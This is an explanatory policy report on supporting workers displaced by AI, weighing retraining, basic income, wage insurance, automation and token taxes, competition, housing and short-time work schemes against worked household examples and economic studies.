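Early evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance found little benefit. A study of people who joined in the late 1980s found that training had no substantial effect on their earnings in the first three years. In 2011 the economists Kara Reynolds and John Palatucci found no gain for participants overall, but participants who took courses were 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to find a job than those who did not. A Labor Department evaluation in 2012 found that participants took about four years to catch up with similar unemployed people who had not joined. Workers in these studies chose whether to join or take courses, so those who did may have differed from those who did not in ways that affected the results.

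*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) uses a better comparison. The Labor Department assigned applications to investigators more or less at random, and some investigators approved far more than others, so workers with a lenient investigator got help that similar workers were refused. Those who got help gave up about $10,000 of income while they trained. After ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than those who were refused, though by then they no longer earned more per year.

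A gain of that size is large compared with the dismissed worker's gap of $67,500, but it comes late, and three-quarters of her gap falls in the first three years, when training would lower her income further.

Short courses designed with particular employers have raised pay in randomised trials. The economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed several of these trials and found that participants earned 14 to 39 per cent more in the year after training. Most participants were low-paid workers screened for motivation and basic skills, so a 50-year-old accountant starting again in another field might gain much less.

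Retraining also helps only if there are jobs to train for. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote in The American Prospect that funding only training during mass unemployment could be "like offering swimming lessons to passengers of the Titanic". The retraining queues in *Too fast to adjust* give this objection some support.

Wyden's bill would address lost income through a programme called Transition Wages, for people displaced by AI who go back to study. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) notes that many recent bills in Congress focus on training.

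### Cash for everyone

A universal basic income, a regular payment to every adult whatever they earn, would reach the worker without a claim or an investigation. She would already be receiving it when she lost her job, and it would also reach graduates and freelancers. At $1,000 a month it would fill 105 of her gap of 135, but it would cover only three-fifths of what she needed in the first year.

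A universal payment would also go to people who lost no pay. Giving $12,000 a year to all 276 million Americans aged 16 and over, as counted by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, would cost $3.3 trillion, about a tenth of national output and 45 times the $74 billion estimated above. Higher taxes could recover the money from people who don't need it. A payment to someone who then paid $12,000 more in tax would cost the government nothing on balance, but higher tax rates might discourage some people from working.

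In most trials, people have worked slightly less when they received such payments. In the largest recent American trial, which Sam Altman helped to fund, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50. Those with the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others, and their yearly income from other sources was about $1,500 lower, which offset about an eighth of the extra money. In a Finnish trial, 2,000 unemployed people received €560 a month in 2017 and 2018 whether or not they found work. They worked about as much as other unemployed people, or slightly more.

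Trials like these can't show what would happen if everyone got the money. Tenants competing for the same flats could bid up rents, and people would have to pay taxes to fund the payments. Alaska pays nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, and the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no fall in overall employment there. But the dividend was only $1,000 in 2025, a twelfth of what the American trial paid in a year.

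A basic income continues even after prices fall enough to make up for lost pay. That would be wasteful if AI caused a temporary gap, but useful if it permanently reduced the demand for labour. In Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), a reprint from *The New York Times*, Anton Korinek argues that existing programmes were built for temporary shocks and that the shock from AI might be more permanent.

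### When the losers are hard to identify

Targeted aid is much cheaper, but someone has to decide who qualifies. For Trade Adjustment Assistance, government investigators had to judge whether imports had caused each layoff. They could demand confidential company records but still had trouble separating the effects of trade from those of new technology. Proving that AI caused a layoff would be at least as hard.

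Eligibility for Third Way's wage insurance and Wyden's Transition Wages would depend on the cause of the job loss, which an employer might misreport. It might blame AI to help its staff qualify, or deny using AI to avoid bad publicity.

Insurance that covers every job loss would avoid the need to establish why each worker was displaced, at a small fraction of the cost of a basic income. The estimate of $74 billion a year already includes workers displaced for any reason. Such insurance would still exclude people who never got a first job and freelancers who lose clients. A jobseeker's allowance would help the first group, and Anthropic suggests monthly payments for new entrants who can't find work after a documented search, though only once unemployment is around 10 per cent. The case for universal cash is strongest if most losses take forms that no test can detect, such as slowly falling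 pay in occupations where nobody is laid off.

### The proposals of 2026 and who would pay

The economists' joint statement of July 2026, *We Must Act Now*, contains no plan for income support. Korinek, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Tom Cunningham organised it, and more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). ABC News reported that its four sentences call for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards complementing people. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist, signed it but thought it too weak because it gave governments no principle to follow. A more detailed statement would probably have attracted fewer signatures, since economists disagree about the size of the problem and the remedy.

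In April, OpenAI published a policy paper that proposes automatically increasing unemployment benefits, wage insurance and cash aid when measures of job displacement pass set levels (Brave New Coin). It also suggests a public wealth fund and higher capital gains taxes on top earners, which The Decoder describes as early ideas. The automatic increases would need a reliable measure of displacement by AI, which doesn't exist.

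Anthropic proposes giving Americans investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies, but concedes that these would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours mechanisms such as a basic income if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour. He would fund it with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic has an interest in making fast adoption of AI politically acceptable, and it has not estimated what its plans would cost.

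Most of the bills in Congress would make the AI industry pay. Wyden wants to impose an excise tax on data-centre operators and end several of their tax breaks, with some of the money going to displaced workers. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would require the companies that gain most from AI to pay into a federal trust fund for training and a stronger safety net (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren would tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use, according to Fortune (2026).

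Bernie Sanders proposes a one-time tax that would transfer 50 per cent of the largest AI companies' equity to a public fund. The summary of his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* cites Alaska's dividend as a model. If the fund could safely pay out 4 per cent a year, an annual dividend of $1,000 for each of 276 million people would require about $6.9 trillion, so the companies would need a combined value of nearly $14 trillion. A dividend of $1,000 a month would require a fund twelve times as large.

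Faster growth could eventually help fund income support, but the money would come late. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) consider a case in which AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth in most of the private economy and nobody loses a job. Output is about 5 per cent higher after ten years and 16 per cent higher after thirty. Federal debt after thirty years is 136 per cent of output instead of 175 per cent. About 30 points of that 39-point difference come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy, so the improvement would be smaller if Congress spent more on displaced workers.

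Most of the dismissed worker's gap falls in the first three years, long before growth has added much to tax revenue. To cover it, the government would have to borrow the money or tax the gains that AI companies and their shareholders have already made.

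## Policies that lower prices sooner or slow job losses

Income support covers the gap between lost pay and cheaper goods. Governments can also try to shrink the gap by getting savings to shoppers sooner or by slowing job losses. In the household example, the dismissed worker needs payments of 135 if the price of the basket takes seven years to fall to 85. If the price fell to 85 in the first year, she would need 75. The table shows what she would need if a policy took longer to work and the price followed its original path until then.

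| Year in which the basket reaches 85 | Payments she needs | Saved by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 60 |
| 2 | 90 | 45 |
| 3 | 105 | 30 |
| 4 | 117 | 18 |
| 5 | 126 | 9 |
| 7 (no policy) | 135 | 0 |

Slower automation shrinks her gap less directly. If her layoff and the price cuts both came two years later, she would still need 135. She gains only if the extra time helps her find a better job, or leaves fewer people competing for it.

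### Competition

More competition among the firms that sell to households would raise pass-through. In the kettle example, the shop price would have fallen by 10 per cent instead of 5 if rivals had forced the factory and the shop to pass on the whole cost saving.

Cutting tariffs can increase competition within a year or two, but the extra imports also eliminate factory jobs, as they did after 2000. Competition lawsuits avoid that problem but take far longer. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, won in August 2024 and got a ruling on remedies in September 2025. A worker dismissed when a case began would get almost no help from a price cut five years later.

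Competition among the suppliers of AI has mixed effects, because a lower price for AI also makes it worthwhile to replace more people. Suppose three employees cost 100, 60 and 40 a year, and AI could do any of their jobs at a true cost of 30. If AI were priced between 60 and 100, it would be worthwhile to replace only the first employee, but if competition pushed the price down to 30, it would be worthwhile to replace all three.

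| Yearly fee for the AI | Jobs replaced | Pay lost | Savings employers could pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 100 | 5 |
| 50 | 2 | 160 | 60 |
| 30 | 3 | 200 | 110 |

With a fee of 95, two of the three employees keep their jobs, but the third loses hers and the goods she buys hardly get cheaper. A lower fee helps her and harms the other two.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model of the whole economy. Some workers, such as translators, compete with AI, and others, such as machine-learning engineers, are needed to build it. A monopolist charges more for AI than competing suppliers would, so firms adopt less of it. Fewer workers are displaced and their pay falls less, but the economy also produces less, which leaves less to share with those workers.

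Jackson and Kanik consider two remedies, a price cap and a tax on the monopolist's profits. Early in the transition, profits are too small to compensate the workers who compete with AI, so the government also has to tax the people who build it. Later, a profit tax alone is enough. The model has no unemployment and no delay in prices, so it can't show whether the compensation would arrive in time.

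Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the owners of other models can charge. Governments can encourage these models much faster than they can win a lawsuit. But the table suggests that open-weight models would also speed up job losses, so they help displaced workers most if income support is already in place.

### Housing, electricity and free services

Building more homes would lower rent, the biggest expense for tenants who lose their jobs, but it takes years. An American apartment block usually takes well over a year to build, and getting permission can add years. In 2016, Auckland, New Zealand, allowed denser building across most of its residential land. The economist Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy estimated that six years later rents were roughly a quarter lower than they would have been without the change.

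If the dismissed worker's rent is 30 a year, cutting it by a quarter saves her 7.5. In the household example, she would get that saving in the sixth year, when she needs only 3. Housing reform therefore does little for somebody laid off now, but it could greatly help people laid off in the 2030s. It would also stop landlords from raising rents to capture what tenants save elsewhere.

New power stations also take years to start operating. American projects that opened in 2023 had typically asked to join the grid about five years earlier. Data centres could relieve the pressure sooner by using less power at the busiest times. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the existing grid could serve about 76 gigawatts of new demand if those customers cut their yearly use by about 0.25 per cent. But electricity is a small part of most budgets. A household that spends 5 per cent of its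 income on electricity would save about 0.3 per cent of its income if the whole 7 per cent price rise of 2025 were reversed.

Governments can provide some services free within a year or two. The US tax agency announced Direct File, a free online system for filing tax returns, in 2023 and opened it in 2024. By official estimates, its first 140,000 users saved about $5.6 million in fees, or $40 each. The government dropped it after two tax seasons.

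AI could let governments do the same with legal advice, tutoring and translation. If these services made up 5 per cent of the dismissed worker's basket and became free in the second year, the payments she needs would fall from 135 to 112. The real saving would probably be smaller, because people who have just lost most of their pay tend to stop buying these services. Free services can arrive in time to help her, but they cover much less of her spending than cheaper housing, which would arrive late.

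### The case for a temporary tax on automation

Economists usually advise against taxing machines. In 1971, Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government with enough kinds of tax should redistribute income without influencing firms' choice of equipment, because taxing equipment reduces the total output available to share. Economic arguments for an automation tax therefore assume some limit on what the government can do.

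*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models a government that can see what people earn but not which jobs they could do. If the government gives aid to everyone who earns as little as a routine worker, an engineer can work just a few hours, earn that amount and claim the same aid. A robot tax raises routine workers' pay relative to engineers', so engineers have less reason to do this and the government can give more aid. In the paper, "robots" means any equipment or software that replaces routine workers and helps other workers.

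People in the model choose a routine or non-routine occupation when they start work and can't change it. The robot tax helps older routine workers, who made their choice before robots became cheap. Keeping the tax to help future routine workers would discourage young people from learning other skills, so the best tax falls to zero once the older workers retire. The table shows the best tax in the main version and in two variations, as a percentage of a robot's price.

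| | First decade | Second decade | Third decade | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version, starting in 2018 | 5.1 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Robot costs fall as fast as computer prices did in 1995–2015 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Main version, starting in 1988 | 9.1 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0 |

When robots get cheaper faster, the robot tax starts higher but ends sooner. Rebelo and colleagues explain that when robots are very cheap, the tax reduces output more, and routine workers work so few hours that it helps them little.

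The overall benefit of the temporary robot tax is equivalent to a 0.21 per cent rise in consumption, or about $125 a year for a household that spends $60,000. Older routine workers gain as much as 2.2 per cent, and older non-routine workers lose about as much. The government also has to end the tax as promised. Every later generation will include older routine workers, so a government that reconsidered the plan would want to tax robots again.

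This plan suits AI less well because it relies on young people being able to train for safe occupations, and the non-routine group includes many of the office jobs that AI now affects. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile when office workers start to consider moving into manual jobs, which could happen soon, according to the paper.

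### How large the tax should be

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2022) calculate the best tax on robots from estimates of how robots changed pay at different points on the American pay scale between 1990 and 2007. This method doesn't require modelling how robots and people work together. Robots widened pay gaps, which makes redistribution through the income tax harder. The best robot tax equals that harm per dollar spent on robots.

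The paper's main estimate is 4.3 per cent, and other assumptions give 3.8 to 6.4 per cent. Dizikes (2022) reports in *Should we tax robots?* that the published version gives a range of 1 to 3.7 per cent.

The same method gives a tax of only 0.07 per cent on Chinese imports, which affected pay gaps about as much as robots did. Americans spent about nine times as much on those imports as on robots, so the harm per dollar was much smaller. Spending on AI is also far larger than spending on robots was in 2007, so AI would have to widen pay gaps much more than robots did to justify a tax of 4 per cent.

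Costinot and Werning find that the best tax on machines falls as machines improve, even though inequality rises, because each additional machine then does less harm. If the income tax is badly designed, reforming it may do far more good than taxing machines.

Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* finds that the best policy can be to subsidize robots. A robot tax helps routine workers, who often earn middle wages, so it may widen the gap between them and the lowest-paid manual workers.

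### Workers who cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that a tax on automation can be justified even without the aim of reducing inequality. The dismissed worker earns 60 now and expects to earn 100 in year 9. She would like to borrow against that later income, but banks rarely lend to people who have just lost their jobs. An extra 10 this year is therefore worth much more to her than an extra 10 in year 9. A firm deciding when to automate can borrow, so apart from interest it values income in the two years equally. It automates too early because it ignores how much more she needs the money now.

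In their model, just over half of workers start in occupations that machines can take over. Workers get occasional chances to move, may be unemployed on the way, and become 18 per cent less productive when they change occupation. They can't borrow, and unemployment benefit replaces 40 per cent of their pay. The government can tax automation but can't pay displaced workers enough to make up for their inability to borrow.

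The best tax starts at about 5 per cent of the cost of automation, rises to about 7 per cent over ten years and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With this tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16.

| Group | Change |
|---|---|
| Workers who start in automated occupations | +0.80 |
| Other current workers | −0.19 |
| Future generations | −0.08 |
| Overall | +0.20 |

The overall gain is very uncertain. A 2022 draft of *Inefficient Automation* estimated it at 4 per cent, twenty times the published estimate. Beraja and Zorzi based the published estimate on how American wages have changed since 1980, and found larger gains when wages diverge faster than they did over that period. A fast AI transition could therefore strengthen the case for a tax.

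In this model, a government that could give displaced workers enough money would have no reason to tax automation. Matching the benefit of the tax would take about $20,000 for each worker in an automated occupation. If half of the 164 million working Americans were in such occupations, the total would be about $1.6 trillion, or about $84 billion a year over 25 years at 2 per cent interest. The annual amount is far more than Trade Adjustment Assistance ever spent, but close to the $74 billion a year needed to fill the gap for everyone who now loses a long-held job. The country could therefore afford income support instead of the tax, but Congress has been unwilling to fund it.

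### What a small tax would do

A 5 per cent tax on automation saves a job only where the program is barely cheaper than the employee. If the program costs 30 and the employee costs 100, the tax raises the program's cost to 31.5 and she still loses her job. If the program costs 96, the tax raises its cost to 100.8 and she keeps her job. Buyers lose little in that case, since automation would have saved them at most 4. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, where each layoff reduces other firms' sales, the seven-firm example would need a tax of 30 per job, as much as the AI costs.

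Slowing automation also delays cheaper goods, though a small tax does not delay them much. If automation follows a smooth curve and the tax moves its halfway point from 16 years to 22, about 27 per cent of it will have happened after ten years, instead of 35 per cent. If complete automation would make the basket 15 per cent cheaper, the basket would cost about 1.3 per cent more after ten years with the tax than without it. Someone earning 60 would lose less than 1 a year, compared with the 40 she would lose in a layoff. But everybody pays the higher price, including people who were never going to lose their jobs.

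The other main objections are practical:

- Officials would have to decide what counts as automation. A spreadsheet replaces some clerks and helps others. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the research, cites scholars who doubt that governments could define or administer such a tax.
- Firms could avoid it by using AI from abroad. A robot has to stand in a factory, but software can run in another country. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) attributes this objection to Palmer Luckey, who also warns that enforcing the tax would require surveillance.
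- A tax on robots could miss most of the profit. In the same simulation, competition drives the return on robots towards zero, while the lasting profit goes to the owners of AI as licence fees.

Bill Gates proposed taxing robots to replace the tax that displaced workers used to pay. Rebelo and colleagues disagree, because automation raises output and total tax revenue in their model. Hötte and colleagues found that growth in robot use was associated with lower tax revenue in 19 European countries before 2008 but had no detectable effect afterwards. Gates's argument would be stronger if AI shifted much more income from workers to owners than robots did. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, governments can afford to support displaced workers only if they tax the profits from AI, because income-tax revenue shrinks along with wages.

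### Taxes that governments have tried or proposed

No large country has put a general tax on automation. South Korea came closest when it reduced a tax credit for investment in automation, a change many people call the first robot tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* cites a study suggesting that the change may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. Nevada taxes rides in driverless vehicles, and Geneva's parliament proposed a tax on automated checkouts. European Union policymakers considered a robot tax but did not adopt one.

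American tax law favours machines over workers. Rebelo and colleagues cite estimates that the effective tax rate on income from equipment and software fell from about 10 to 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform. The tax law of July 2025 permanently let firms deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. Congress could slow automation by reversing that change, without having to define which machines count as robots. But this would also raise the cost of tractors, hospital scanners and other equipment that helps people work.

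Several recent proposals would tax AI by the token. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a charge on each token, and the Michigan politician Mallory McMorrow included a "Token Tax" in a plan to protect workers. Tokens are easy to count, but a firm would pay the same tax per token whether it used them to replace a clerk or to help one write faster.

A fixed charge per token would also become outdated quickly. Altman estimated that the price of a token fell 150-fold between early 2023 and mid-2024, so a charge set at 5 per cent of the price at the start of that period would have been more than seven times the price by the end. A percentage tax would avoid this problem. Wyden's proposed tax on data-centre operators would be easier to collect, but operators could pass it on to everyone who uses AI.

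### Notice and shorter hours

Laws that require advance notice delay layoffs by weeks or months but don't change which jobs firms automate. American employers with at least 100 staff generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closure. New York requires 90 days and covers smaller firms. In Germany, the legal minimum notice rises to seven months for workers who have been with the same employer for 20 years.

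For a worker who would otherwise be unemployed, 60 days' notice is worth about 16 per cent of a year's pay, and seven months' notice about 58 per cent. Notice also lets her look for work while she still has a job. That could matter as much as the money, because a quicker return to work accounted for most of the gain from American wage insurance.

Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who file layoff notices whether automation or AI contributed. In the first months, hardly any said it had. This supports the earlier worry that aid for people who lose jobs to AI would depend on what employers chose to report.

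Short-time work lets a firm cut everyone's hours instead of dismissing some of its staff, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. Germany's scheme generally pays 60 per cent of lost take-home pay, or 67 per cent for parents, normally for up to a year. About half of American states have similar schemes, but few employers use them. German output fell by more than 5 per cent in 2009, yet unemployment hardly rose, partly because well over a million people were on short-time work.

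These schemes are meant for temporary slumps, but they could also help a firm that needs fewer people permanently. The firm of 100 that needs 10 per cent less labour and loses 2 per cent of its staff each month could shorten everyone's hours slightly for just over five months, until enough people had left voluntarily. Replacing 60 per cent of the lost pay would cost the government about 1.3 times one employee's yearly pay. Ten layoffs like the dismissed worker's would leave gaps totalling 13.5 times that yearly pay.

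The firm would still hire about ten fewer people, so young workers looking for a first job would bear some of the loss. If AI cut the labour the firm needed by a third, waiting for enough people to leave would take about 20 months, longer than Germany normally allows.

Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais studied Italy's short-time work scheme during the Great Recession. The scheme kept many people in their jobs, but low-productivity firms were especially likely to use it, and when the slump lasted, it kept workers from moving to better employers. If governments used such schemes for jobs threatened by automation, they could limit that harm by setting a fixed end date and letting staff train or look for other work during the hours cut.
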